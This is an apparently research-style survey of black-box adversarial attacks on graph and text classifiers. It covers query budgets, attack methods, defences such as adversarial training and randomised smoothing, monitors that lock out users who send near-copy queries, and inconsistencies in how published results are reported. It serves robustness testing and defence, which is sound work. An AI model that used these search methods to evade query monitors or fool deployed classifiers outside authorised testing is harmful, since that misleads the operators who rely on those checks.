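Cluster Attack does best with three targets, when each could have its own new node. With ten targets, most have to share a new node, and its lead shrinks to two points. The feature search therefore seems to contribute more than the clustering, although grouping the targets at random did worse than clustering them. Nettack needs no queries because it works on a surrogate model trained on the graph's data.

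The attack needs many queries, and a tester with a budget of 1,000 could not test every feature for even one target. Wang and colleagues found that it still performed well with 40% of the queries, but that is about 8,000 for ten targets. On the much larger ogbn-arxiv citation graph, it used 56,000 queries for 12 targets and succeeded on 67% of them, compared with 45% for TDGIA, an injection attack that uses no queries.

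These results also leave out the protection for neighbouring nodes described in the previous section. When the attack gave more weight to that protection, more neighbours kept their labels.

### Reinforcement learning for one new node

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, which adds one node with one edge to the graph. TIRBA trains one network to choose the new node's features and another to estimate how well the attack is going. The reward is the increase in the classifier's loss after each action. To narrow the search, TIRBA steers the features towards the average for the target's second most likely label. Removing this guidance lowered performance more than removing any other part of the method.

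Lan and Yuan report the share of all target nodes with a wrong label, including those the classifier mislabelled before the attack. For a GCN on Cora, TIRBA raised this share from 19.8% to 63.8%. If the nodes that were already mislabelled stayed that way, TIRBA succeeded on about 55% of the others. By the same calculation, the best other attack, which follows a gradient, reached about 35%, and a random node reached 5%. On the Pubmed citation graph, a random node succeeded on about 51% of papers and TIRBA on 85%, so a large part of TIRBA's success there has little to do with reinforcement learning.

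TIRBA's main tests allow only one edge, which always goes to the target. The attack therefore has no edges to choose, so these tests can't evaluate its main selling point, which is choosing features and edges together. The paper also gives no query counts, so it is unclear how large a query budget TIRBA needs.

### Blackknife: rewiring without queries

*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacks graphs with several types of nodes, such as films linked to actors and directors. The tester needs no replies from the classifier, but has to know the true labels and direct links of all the target nodes, and the features of the nodes involved. The targets are 10% of the films, papers or authors that the classifier labels.

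Blackknife trains a surrogate model on this information and lets every possible link have a strength between 0 and 1. It follows the surrogate's gradient to find links that push the target towards a wrong label, then rounds the result to whole links. It must replace each removed link with one of the same type (a film that loses an actor gains another), so the target's degree stays the same.

The table shows success rates against HGT, a classifier designed for heterogeneous graphs, with up to three replacements. The other published attacks could make six separate changes. The figures for random replacement are Blackknife's success rates minus its reported advantage over random replacement.

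| Dataset | Random replacement | RL-S2V | Best other published attack | Blackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, papers | 32% | 10% | 41% (HGAttack) | 84% |
| DBLP, authors | 41% | 48% | 59% (GHAttack) | 69% |
| IMDB, films | 39% | 19% | 50% (GHAttack) | 63% |

Blackknife has a clear lead, but random replacement also beats at least one published attack on every dataset. The results for RL-S2V look especially unreliable. Against another classifier on IMDB, its success rate fell from 26% when allowed two changes to 10% when allowed six. A higher limit should not lower the success rate, because an attack can always stop early. The policy was probably poorly trained, so beating it is weak evidence for a new method.

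Blackknife may work without queries because a node's direct neighbours and features carry enough information about its label. A separate model that used only this local information correctly labelled 92% of test papers on ACM, 79% of authors on DBLP and 56% of films on IMDB. Blackknife's success rate is also highest on ACM, followed by DBLP and then IMDB. The attack suits a tester with plenty of labelled data. Gao and colleagues note that it is less useful when only a few target nodes are visible.

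### Tuning, target choice and simple baselines

Ngo and colleagues examined several problems, including weak baselines, in their 2026 benchmark of about 453,000 experiments. The seven attacks they tested have access to the classifier's training data, and most use surrogate models, but none queries the classifier. The findings still matter for query-based attacks, which use the same graphs and classifiers.

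Many studies attack a classifier with fixed settings, although in practice its owner would choose the settings that work best on validation data. Tuning the settings this way changed the measured success of one attack, SGA, against the classifier GIN by an average of 15 percentage points. The tuned classifiers were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but some were harder to attack on Pubmed.

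**Target choice.** Most studies target ten nodes that the classifier labels with high confidence, ten with low confidence, and 20 at random. This can leave out nodes with many links. Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. On the nodes with the most links, average misclassification rates were only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. Cluster Attack also succeeded less often on nodes with more links. A study can therefore report a high success rate because its targets have few links.

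L¹D-RND, a simple baseline, uses nodes' degrees and features to choose which links to change, without gradients or a surrogate. With one change on Cora, it misled a GCN on 13% of targets, compared with 32% for the best attack. But against classifiers with defences, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 comparisons of attacks made after training. It also did well on graphs whose linked nodes usually have different labels, though its results there varied widely. On one such graph, its success rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points.

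Anyone reusing the benchmark should check the code against the printed procedure, which counts a correct label as a successful attack.

The most useful simple baseline for query-based attacks is random flips under the same limits and query budget. The GRABNEL paper is unusual in including a strong random search that uses the same stages as the full attack.

### What carries over from text

Surrogate functions work for both texts and graphs, but they measure similarity differently. In the attack of Lee and colleagues, two texts are similar if they have the same words in the same positions. GRABNEL compares how many times patterns occur anywhere in the graph. If joining two nodes that each have two neighbours raises the loss, the surrogate predicts a similar effect from joining other such nodes. The attack can therefore use one query result to choose among many edge flips, which helps when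 it can query only 40 of them.

Making one change at a time also works for both text and graphs, since it avoids searching every combination and tends to find small changes first. Bandit methods transfer less directly between the two, because PivotAttack uses them to compare separate sets of words, while the graph attack searches a continuous space with thousands of dimensions.

Unlike texts, which are separate inputs, the nodes of a citation graph are connected. Changing a paper's links also changes the information that reaches its neighbours, which may change their predicted labels. A tester who attacks 100 papers one after another has to restore the graph after each attack, as Gao and colleagues do, or the later results will depend on the earlier attacks. The tester should also check how many other nodes changed labels.

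If one submission returns scores for every node, a tester can also save queries by trying changes at several distant targets at once. Most graph neural networks classify each node using only neighbours within a few steps, so changes far enough apart barely affect one another. Papers therefore need to state whether a query count covers one target or all of them.

Graphs also lack an agreed equivalent of the sentence encoder, so a tester can't discard candidates that change a graph's meaning before querying the classifier. GRABNEL uses its pattern counts only to predict the classifier's scores, not to check whether a changed graph keeps its meaning.

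This problem doesn't arise in tasks where a program can calculate the correct label, such as counting components or checking whether a graph contains a ring. These tasks are useful for comparing search methods if the graphs are large enough that trying every flip would exceed the query budget.

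## How many queries a search needs, and what defences add

The attacks described so far use from a few queries per text to more than 100,000. Counting the possible replies gives a lower bound on the number of queries a search needs, and a formula for random guessing gives a number that a good search should beat.

### What the replies can distinguish

With two labels, a label-only reply has two possible values, so B replies can form at most 2^B different sequences. A search that makes no random choices always ends with the same text after the same replies, so it can end with at most 2^B different texts. If any of the 51⁸ versions of the earlier review could be the only one that flips the label, the tester needs 2^B ≥ 51⁸, or

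B ≥ 8 log₂ 51 = 45.4

The search therefore needs at least 46 queries. If at most two words may change, there are only 70,400 versions and the minimum falls to 17. For the full 51⁸ versions, the minimum is 23 queries if the classifier returns one of four labels, and five if it returns scores to three decimal places.

These minimums are far too low for planning, because they assume that every reply halves the number of remaining texts. If one of N texts flips the label and the others give no hint about which, each failed query rules out only the text it tested. The working text is equally likely to be anywhere in the testing order, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 queries on average. For 70,400 versions, that is about 35,200 queries, and a tester with 100 queries has a 0.14% chance of success.

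### Random trials

Usually more than one of the allowed texts flips the label. If a fraction p of them do, B random trials find at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B. This is the formula used earlier for 100 trials, and the table applies it to other budgets.

| Share p that flips the label | Success with 50 queries | Success with 100 | Success with 1,000 | Queries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
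| 10% | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |

Using the average value of p overestimates the success rate across a dataset. Suppose p is 2% for half the texts and zero for the rest. The average is 1%, but 100 queries per text succeed on only 43% of the texts, and no budget can raise the rate above 50%.

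A stricter similarity threshold usually lowers p, because the large changes that are more likely to flip the label are also more likely to fail the threshold. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidate texts flip the label, so p is 5% and 59 queries give a 95% chance of success. A threshold of 0.9 might leave 2,000 texts, of which 20 flip the label. This lowers p to 1%, and the tester needs almost 300 queries for the same chance. An even stricter threshold might leave 300 texts, none of which flips the label, so no search can succeed, and the tester can prove this by querying all 300.

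If the threshold removed the same share of working and failing texts, p would stay the same and the search would need no extra queries. TextFooler's success dropped sharply under the strict filters of Morris and colleagues, which suggests that this rarely happens.

### Why real attacks need fewer queries

Random search does not use earlier replies to choose which text to try next. Suppose a review has eight replaceable words and 400 possible one-word changes, and the only changes that flip the label are 10 that replace "charming". Trying the 400 in random order takes 36 queries on average to find a flip. If the tester first deletes each of the eight words in turn, and the score changes most when "charming" is deleted, the tester can skip the 350 changes to other words. The search then takes about five more queries, or about 13 in total.

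Transfer can also save the ranking queries, because p is higher among the first texts tried when the tester starts with a list of substitutions that worked on similar models.

### When greedy search comes close to the best result

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove that finding the best m words to replace is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also give a condition under which greedy search gets close. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that the tester can reach by changing only words in the set S. This function is submodular if, for every set X inside a larger set Y and every word w outside both,

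f(X + w) − f(X) ≥ f(Y + w) − f(Y)

In other words, each extra word adds less as the set grows. The best m words can't add more together than the sum of what each would add alone, so at least one of them closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to the best result. A greedy step does at least as well. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is 25% for two words and never more than 1/e, or 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

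The guaranteed score may be too low to flip the label. Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 1, the label flips when that score reaches 7, and the best two changes raise it to 8. Greedy search is guaranteed only to reach 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 6.25, so it could miss an adversarial example that exists.

With eight words and 50 candidates each, two greedy steps take 400 + 350 = 750 queries, compared with 70,400 for trying every change to one or two words. However, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover practical searches, because they keep their earlier replacements fixed, while f(S) takes the best combination of replacements for all the words in S.

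Lei and colleagues state the condition for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network with non-overlapping word windows, non-negative final weights, and no softmax or dropout. The other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. They tested a convolutional network with three-word windows and dropout, and an LSTM with 512 hidden units, so the theorems don't apply to either model.

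The convolutional theorem also fails in a simple case that meets its stated conditions. Suppose two neighbouring words share a window whose value is 0, another window's value is 1, and replacing either word adds 1 to the first window. The network keeps only the largest value, which stays at 1 after one replacement and rises to 2 after both, so the second replacement adds more than the first. The theorem would hold if each window had only one changeable word and each word had only one candidate replacement.

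BERT can break the condition in the same way if either of two words, such as "charming" and "delightful", is enough on its own to keep the label. Experiments give better evidence for greedy search. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on MR, it came within about six percentage points of beam search, which uses more queries.

### Query complexity

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study an attacker who queries a classifier and must then fix a rule for changing every possible input, without further queries. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the correct labels and the learning method, but not the training data. They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets such an attacker cause at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge could cause, for 99% of training sets.

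Let s be the largest share of the possible trained classifiers that any single rule can defeat, and let κ be the accepted risk of failure. Then the number of queries q must satisfy

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

The same counting argument applies here. The replies to q queries can lead to at most 2^q rules. Each rule covers at most a share s of the classifiers, and together they must cover at least 1 − κ, so 2^q · s ≥ 1 − κ. If s is one in a million and κ is 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

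The number of queries an attack needs can depend heavily on the learning method. For points on two parallel lines, Głuch and Urbanke prove that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, takes a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to the number of training points. Each point affects the boundary only near itself, so the attacker has to explore everywhere. If the classifier instead separated the same points with a straight line, the attacker could find its boundary with two binary searches, however large the training set.

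Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy:

q ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ))

Here δ is the error rate on ordinary inputs, η is the error rate under the best possible attack, and C allows for inputs that are harder than average. The bound is very weak for text classifiers at their current accuracy. With C = 1, an ordinary error rate of 5% and an error rate under attack of 95%, it is 2.7, which guarantees only that an attacker needs at least three queries. Even an ordinary error rate of one in a million would raise it only to 19.

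The setting also differs from this report's. The theorems cover classifiers with two labels and inputs that can change by tiny amounts, and q counts the queries for all inputs together. This makes q more like the number of queries needed to build a surrogate or a substitution list than a query budget per text. Głuch and Urbanke treat the number of queries needed to attack one given input as a separate question.

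*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts the queries needed for a given set of inputs, which is closer to a tester's budget. Its perfect attacker finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, so a failed attack would prove that the input is robust. The text searches described earlier can guarantee this only if they try every allowed text.

### The regret bound for the graph bandit attack

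Wang and colleagues give their graph attack a guarantee in terms of regret, which compares the losses over T queries with those of the best allowed set of edge flips, s*:

Reg(T) = E[Σ L(s_t)] − T · L(s*)

If the loss is convex, regret provably grows no faster than √N · T^(3/4), where N is the number of nodes and T is the number of queries. The average regret per query is therefore at most proportional to √N/T^(1/4), so the choices get close to the best one if T is large enough.

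On Cora, 50 queries are far too few for the bound on average regret to be informative. With N = 2,708 and T = 50, √N/T^(1/4) is about 20, and the bound multiplies this by a constant that is at least 3.5 in the proof. Average regret can never exceed 2, because the loss lies between −1 and 1. The bound falls below 2 only after about 66 million queries.

The proof also assumes a convex loss, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge graph neural networks generally don't have. It sets the step size to a negative number, which would move the search towards a higher loss. With a positive step size, one term of the bound grows in proportion to T, so the average regret no longer has to shrink. The attack's measured success rates don't depend on this proof, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them.

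### Theory for label-only image attacks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, analyse searches that move every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Ideally, each move has the same sign as the gradient. They prove that random directions will include one with a cosine of at least ζ to the gradient, except with probability δ, after

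m ≥ ln(1/δ) · exp(Cdζ²)

tries, where d is the number of pixel values and C is at least 1. This is the random-trial formula with p = exp(−Cdζ²). A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so an even chance of reaching a cosine of just 0.1 would take 1.5 × 10¹³ tries with C = 1. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only about 195.)

Structured searches avoid most of these queries by changing the signs of whole blocks of pixels and then splitting the blocks, which takes about 12 levels for an image of this size. A second theorem shows that the final direction matches the gradient well if the total error in choosing blocks, summed over all levels, is small. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) gives a related theoretical explanation of why a variant of a similar image search converges faster.

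Neither analysis applies directly to text, because an attacker can only replace a word with another from a list, not adjust it by a small amount. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, while neighbouring words such as "hardly" and "dull" can have opposite effects. Liu, Zhang and colleagues call the loss from mixing opposite effects in one block "gain cancellation". The text attack that deletes half a review at a time has the same weakness.

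### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change in a stated set flips the classifier's label, so neither a larger query budget nor a better search can find a successful change in that set. If the set is small, the tester can get a certificate by trying every change. For example, if the candidate lists allow 400 one-word changes to a text and all 400 keep the label, the text is certified against one-word changes from those lists.

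Larger sets need a calculation, and Li and colleagues describe two families of methods for it. One, **interval bound propagation**, starts with the range of values that each word and its synonyms can take, then works out the possible range after each layer of the network. Suppose a simple classifier adds one score per word and labels the text positive if the total is above zero. The text has three words, whose scores range across their synonyms from 0.8 to 1.5, from −0.6 to −0.2 and from −0.1 to 0.3. The lowest possible total is 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.1, so every combination of synonyms stays positive.

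In a deep network, the calculated ranges are often too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two terms of x − x separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A failed certificate therefore doesn't show that an adversarial example exists. The method also requires access to the network's structure and the list of allowed synonyms.

**Randomised smoothing** classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. Suppose each copy hides 90% of the words and 80% of the copies are labelled positive. One changed word is visible in only 10% of the copies, so at least 70% must still be positive. The guaranteed share falls to 61% with two changed words, 53% with three, and 46% with four, which is no longer a majority. So changing any three words cannot change the classifier's answer. In practice, the owner estimates the 80% from a limited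 number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence.

RanMASK, a smoothing method that hides words, needs no synonym list. Li and colleagues used 100 copies of each AG News text with words hidden, so every query required 100 runs of the model. Accuracy on unchanged AG News texts fell from 94.5% to 91.7%.

A certificate that covers changes to any three words also covers replacing "good" with "bad", which may change the correct label. If it does, the classifier is guaranteed to keep the old label and be wrong, like the over-robust graph classifiers described earlier. Certificates are most useful when the changes they cover preserve the correct label.

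### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes attacks succeed less often but does not stop them all. The simplest version adds adversarial examples made from the training texts to the training set, with their correct labels, and trains the classifier again. Lei and colleagues did this with a fifth of the Yelp training texts. Their LSTM's accuracy rose from 30.0% to 46.7% under attack and from 96.4% to 97.3% on unchanged reviews.

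Other versions change the word vectors during training. Li and colleagues propose FreeLB++, which repeatedly moves the vectors in the direction that increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the result. It took 30 such steps on AG News, so it needs much more computation than ordinary training. The table shows how TextFooler performed against BERT under the generous query limits of Li and colleagues' benchmark.

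| Defence | Accuracy, unchanged AG News | Success, AG News | Queries, AG News | Success, IMDB | Queries, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.5% | 79.6% | 317 | 88.8% | 488 |
| added adversarial texts | 94.4% | 58.9% | 405 | 79.5% | 837 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 46.0% | 419 | 51.0% | 1,026 |
| RanMASK, averaged scores | 91.7% | 58.7% | 583 | 74.6% | 1,493 |

The defences lowered the success rate and raised the number of queries. If training halves the chance that a single random trial succeeds, from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of success within 100 trials falls from 63% to 39%, but 200 trials bring it back to 63%. A success rate for a defended classifier therefore means little without the query budget.

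Some defences rely on having the attack's synonym list. SAFER, another smoothing method, kept 46.6% accuracy under TextFooler when it used the same list as the attack and 31.8% when it didn't. Li and colleagues recommend testing without a shared list, since a model's owner can't control which synonyms an attacker tries.

A defence can also look stronger because its replies carry less information. When SAFER returned vote shares instead of averaged scores, its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 78.6%. Small changes to the text hardly affected the vote shares, so TextFooler lost the signal that guides its search. Adversarial examples may have been just as common, so Li and colleagues advise using averaged scores to test whether a defence works.

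Results for smaller budgets are mixed. Liu and colleagues tested HQA-Attack on AG News with 1,000 queries and no similarity threshold. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.8% without a defence, and to 21.7% when BERT had been trained on examples from HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacements. With SHIELD, which combines several predictors with some randomness, accuracy fell to between 12% and 13%.

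SEP-Attack prepares its texts on surrogate models. Liu and colleagues tested it with 10 queries and the other attacks with 100. The table shows success rates against BERT.

| Attack | AG News, no defence | AG News, HotFlip | AG News, SHIELD | IMDB, no defence | IMDB, HotFlip | IMDB, SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 16.0% | 19.8% | 7.1% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| Bayesian | 40.5% | 30.0% | 39.2% | 45.4% | 45.2% | 37.8% |
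| LeapAttack | 30.4% | 27.6% | 28.2% | 26.1% | 23.2% | 19.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 33.0% | 29.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% | 24.3% | 24.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 58.8% | 33.3% | 47.1% | 99.1% | 85.4% | 97.9% |

With 500 texts per test, differences of up to about six points could be chance, and most of the changes for the first four attacks are no larger than that. The texts that attacks succeed on within 100 queries are probably the most fragile, and these defences seem to have protected few of them. SEP-Attack lost the most on AG News, perhaps because HotFlip training made BERT less like the undefended surrogates.

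Both defences also lowered accuracy on unchanged AG News texts, from 93.0% without a defence to 91.6% with HotFlip training and 88.0% with SHIELD.

Randomness also makes an attack's success harder to measure. If a classifier gives a random wrong answer to 2% of queries, sending the same unchanged text 100 times has an 87% chance of producing at least one wrong label. A tester could count that label as a success even though the attack found no weakness. The tester should therefore send each final text several times and compare its error rate with that of the original.

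### Monitoring for similar queries

Monitoring leaves the classifier as it is and limits how long a search can continue. *You Only Query Once*, a 2021 study of images, describes a rule that locks out any user who sends slight variations of one image more than a set number of times. For text, the owner could store the sentence vectors of each user's recent queries and count how many are close to the new query's vector.

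If a monitor stops a search after a set number of near-copies, that limit replaces the tester's own query budget. With a limit of 20, random trials that each have a chance p = 1% of flipping the label succeed 18% of the time, compared with 63% for 100 trials. With p = 10%, 20 trials still succeed 88% of the time, so monitoring does little to protect texts that are this easy to flip.

To monitor for the near-copies that a search sends, the classifier's owner has to store past queries, which may contain private text, and compare each new query with them. Ordinary users also send near-copies, for example when they edit a draft and check it again. Suppose a service has a million ordinary users and ten attackers, and the monitor catches every attacker but wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary users. It would lock out 1,000 ordinary users, and about 99% of its alarms would be false. Allowing more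 near-copies would reduce the false alarms but let an attacker send more queries before being locked out.

An owner who wants to measure the classifier's own robustness should exempt the authorised tester from the lockout. Otherwise, a low attack success rate could be due to the monitor alone. A separate test with the monitor on can then show how much protection it adds.

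## Counting queries and comparing published results

Two testers can run the same attack on the same classifier with a budget of 100 queries and report different results if they count queries differently. The safest rule is to count every text the attack sends to the tested classifier, including unsuccessful attempts.

### What counts as a query

The query count includes the initial check that the classifier labels the original text correctly. This single query hardly matters with a budget of 1,000, but it uses a tenth of a budget of 10. If an attack begins with random replacements, the queries used for that random start count too. Guo and colleagues include them, and for about 3% of their MR texts the random start alone apparently took more than 50 queries.

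A text that the attack sends twice counts as two queries. If the program caches replies, the repeat uses no query, but the tester should mention the caching because the same attack would need more queries without it. Language models sometimes refuse to answer, and these refusals also use queries. Liang and colleagues leave out the texts on which this happened, and readers need to know how many texts this removed.

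Results should list classifications by surrogate models separately from queries to the tested classifier, because a reader comparing what attacks require needs both numbers. SEP-Attack sends only 10 texts to the tested classifier but classifies far more on its four surrogates. For an AG News text of 43 words with 50 synonyms per word, one round classifies about 43 texts with a word deleted, 450 with a synonym inserted and 24 with a word restored. Over 40 rounds and four surrogates, that could come to about 80,000 classifications for one text, which take computing time but no queries.

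Preparation uses queries when it is done on the tested classifier itself. Enhos and colleagues used about 58,000 queries for practice attacks. Spread over 1,000 texts, that adds 58 queries per text to the 27 they report for the attack.

### Averages that leave out failures

Suppose an attack with a budget of 100 queries per text succeeds on four of ten texts, using 20, 30, 40 and 50 queries, and uses all 100 on each of the other six. The average is 35 queries over the four successes and 74 over all ten texts. Dividing the total of 740 queries by the four successes gives 185 queries per success.

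This can reverse a ranking. Liang and colleagues also attacked a question-answering model on the SQuAD dataset, with a limit of 300 queries. They don't state whether their average query counts include failures. The last two columns assume that the averages cover only successes and that each failed attack used all 300 queries.

| Attack | Success | Reported average | Average with failures | Queries per success |
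|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotAttack | 48.3% | 165 | 235 | 486 |
| LimeAttack | 43.2% | 126 | 225 | 520 |
| TextHoaxer | 45.7% | 213 | 260 | 569 |
| VIWHard | 21.6% | 119 | 261 | 1,208 |

VIWHard has the lowest reported average query count but needs more than twice as many queries per success as any other attack in the table. If the reported averages include failures, it still needs the most, at 551 per success.

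Readers also can't tell from an average alone how many successes an attack would lose under a query cap. A few long searches can raise the average well above what most texts need. TextFooler averages 110 queries per MR text, but with a cap of 100 it succeeds on only about half of the texts.

### What papers call a small budget

Ye and colleagues wrote in 2022 that earlier label-only attacks assumed an unlimited number of queries. Researchers have since used "tight" and similar words for budgets that differ by a factor of 100. The last two columns show each budget divided by the average text length, taken as 20 words for MR and 152 for Yelp.

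| Tests | Description | Queries per text | Per word, MR | Per word, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQA-Attack | tight | 1,000 | 50 | 6.6 |
| HQA-Attack, commercial services | limited by the provider | 350 | 17.5 | not tested |
| PivotAttack | strict | 100 | 5 | 0.7 |
| LBA, smallest budgets | tiny | 50 to 400, by text length | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| SEP-Attack | extremely low | 10 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The PivotAttack tests allow 100 queries. That is generous for MR, where deleting every word one at a time would take only 20, but on Yelp it is less than one query per word. LBA's budgets grow with text length, which makes results on different datasets easier to compare. Guo and colleagues call LBA's largest IMDB budget, 1,000 queries, moderate, while Liu and colleagues call the same number tight in the HQA-Attack tests.

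### LeapAttack on MR: 37.6%, 63.1% or 93.6%

Three papers from 2026 tested LeapAttack, a label-only attack with a random start, against BERT on MR with 100 queries. The success rates they report differ by up to 56 percentage points.

| | PivotAttack tests | SEP-Attack tests | LBA tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 37.6% | 63.1% | 93.57% |
| Texts sampled | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| BERT's accuracy on MR | 85.0% | 96.7% | about 96.4% |
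| Limit on changed words | about 10% | 15% | none |
| Average words changed | 5.0% | not reported | 17.0% |

Success rates rise as the limit on changed words loosens, which is probably the main explanation. In an 18-word review, a 10% limit allows one changed word and a 15% limit allows two. LeapAttack's successes in the LBA tests changed about three words in an average MR text, so most of them would probably exceed a 10% limit. The HQA-Attack tests also had no limit, and their results are consistent with the high figure. In those tests, the random start that LeapAttack shares with the other attacks reduced BERT's accuracy on MR to 1.0% after up to 1,000 queries.

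The limits in the first two columns are partly inferred. Liang and colleagues describe a limit only for PivotAttack, with a base of 10% that can rise with the number of unused queries. But they kept only SST-2 sentences of more than ten tokens because shorter ones left no room for a change, which suggests that a similar limit applied to every attack. For the SEP-Attack tests, Liu and colleagues state the 15% limit as part of the general problem. LeapAttack and HQA-Attack had different success rates in those tests, such as 36.1% and 42.4% on one IMDB classifier. With a shared random start and no limit, their rates should be the same, so some limit probably applied to both.

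The BERT models differ too, but this seems to widen the gap. Guo and colleagues don't give their model's accuracy, but all nine of the different success rates they report for BERT on MR match whole numbers of successes out of 482. The model therefore probably labelled 482 of the 500 texts correctly, or 96.4%. In the PivotAttack tests on MR, LeapAttack's success rate fell steadily as accuracy rose across eight classifiers, from 60.3% at an accuracy of 71.5% to 24.3% at 97.6%. With a BERT that was 96% accurate, Liang and colleagues would probably have got a success rate below 37.6%.

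Some of the difference remains unexplained. On Yelp, LeapAttack reached 6.1% in the PivotAttack tests and 31.7% in the SEP-Attack tests, although the two BERT models were almost equally accurate (96.5% and 97.1%). The limit on changed words is a weaker explanation on Yelp. LeapAttack's successes in the PivotAttack tests changed only 2.6% of the words on average, so raising the limit from 10% to 15% might have added few successes. Different synonym lists or random starts could account for the rest, but nobody has run one group's settings on another group's classifier.

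The HQA-Attack and LBA studies also apparently score similarity on different scales. Volunteers judged LeapAttack's altered MR texts differently too, giving the original label to 84.0% of them in the HQA-Attack study and 67.5% in the LBA study. The LBA study used a budget of 100 queries, which leaves fewer for repairing the texts. Each study used only 50 texts per attack, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

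### TextHoaxer on Yahoo: 91.3% with 100 queries, 15.6% with 1,000

One research group reports much lower attack success rates on Yahoo with 1,000 queries, in the OASIS tests of Chen and colleagues, than with 100 queries, in the PivotAttack tests. Both sets of tests use Qwen2.5 without fine-tuning as the classifier, and a larger budget should not make an attack less successful.

| Attack | 100 queries, PivotAttack tests | 1,000 queries, OASIS tests |
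|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 92.7% | 49.4% |
| VIWHard | 89.2% | 38.5% |
| LeapAttack | 92.8% | 33.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 91.3% | 15.6% |
| TextHacker | 93.1% | 14.2% |

All five attacks that appear in both papers did worse in the OASIS tests, so the cause is probably not specific to TextHoaxer. The stricter limits in those tests, a similarity of at least 0.9 and at most 10% of words changed, probably explain only a small part of the drop. On Yahoo, TextHoaxer's successes with 100 queries changed 3.1% of the words on average. On Yelp, whose texts are almost as long, its successes against BERT changed 3.4% of the words and had an average similarity of 99.4%. Most of the Yahoo successes would therefore probably have met both limits.

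The classifier is a more likely cause. In the PivotAttack tests, Qwen2.5 labelled only 23.7% of Yahoo texts correctly, while random guessing among the ten topics would get about 10%. This left about 237 texts to attack, and the model may have been so unsure of its answers that almost any edit changed them. That would explain why each of the eight attacks succeeded on more than 82% of the texts.

A different prompt could make the classifier much more robust. On SST-2, VIWHard's success against Qwen2.5 fell from 48.1% with the standard prompt to 24.2% when the prompt asked the model to reason step by step, and TextHoaxer's fell from 43.1% to 30.4%. The Yahoo prompt in the PivotAttack tests includes example questions with their labels, although Liang and colleagues call the setting zero-shot, which usually means a prompt without examples. Chen and colleagues publish neither their prompt nor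 the model's accuracy on unchanged texts.

Random variation between runs is far too small to explain the drop. Liang and colleagues report the standard SST-2 setting in two tables, apparently from separate runs, and no attack's success rate differs between them by more than 0.7 points. Most of the 76-point drop for TextHoaxer remains unexplained, so the two figures can't be used to judge the effect of a larger budget. A simple control in such cases would be to make one random synonym replacement in each correctly labelled text and record how often the label changes. If that alone flips half of the labels, a success rate of 91.3% reflects the classifier's instability more than the strength of the attack.

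### Fewer changed words because the texts were easier

An attack that succeeds only on easy texts changes fewer words on average, and TextFooler's results on AG News show how large this effect can be within a single attack. TextFooler makes no random choices and stops at the first success, so if it changes the classifier's label for a text within 100 queries, it produces the same adversarial text with a budget of 300. We can therefore separate the early successes from the later ones in the averages that Guo and colleagues report for three budgets.

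| Queries needed | Share of texts | Average words changed | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | 16.1% | 6.3% | 0.96 |
| 101 to 200 | 20.1% | 13.4% | 0.90 |
| 201 to 300 | 19.7% | 22.1% | 0.85 |

With a budget of 100 queries, TextFooler seems to make small changes. With a budget of 300, the average share of words it changes in successful attacks more than doubles, to 14.4%, although its changes to the easy texts are identical. The increase comes entirely from harder texts that would have counted as failures under the smaller budget.

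Averaging only over successful attacks can also make a stronger attack look worse. Suppose attacks A and B both succeed on the same 100 easy texts and change 5% of the words in each. B also succeeds on 100 harder texts, where A fails, and changes 15% of the words in each. A's average is 5% and B's is 10%, although B did just as well on every text that A succeeded on.

High average similarity can be equally uninformative. On Yelp with 100 queries, each of the eight attacks in the PivotAttack tests had an average similarity between 99.3% and 99.5% but succeeded on fewer than 10% of texts.

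A tester can avoid this problem by comparing the number of changed words and the similarity only on texts where both attacks succeeded. Those texts are the easier ones, so the tester also needs the share of all attacked texts on which each attack succeeded within the same fixed limits.

### A confidence interval for 500 texts

In the SEP-Attack tests, BERT labelled 96.7% of MR texts correctly, so about 484 of the 500 texts were open to attack. LeapAttack succeeded on 63.1% of them. The usual 95% interval for a success rate p on n texts is

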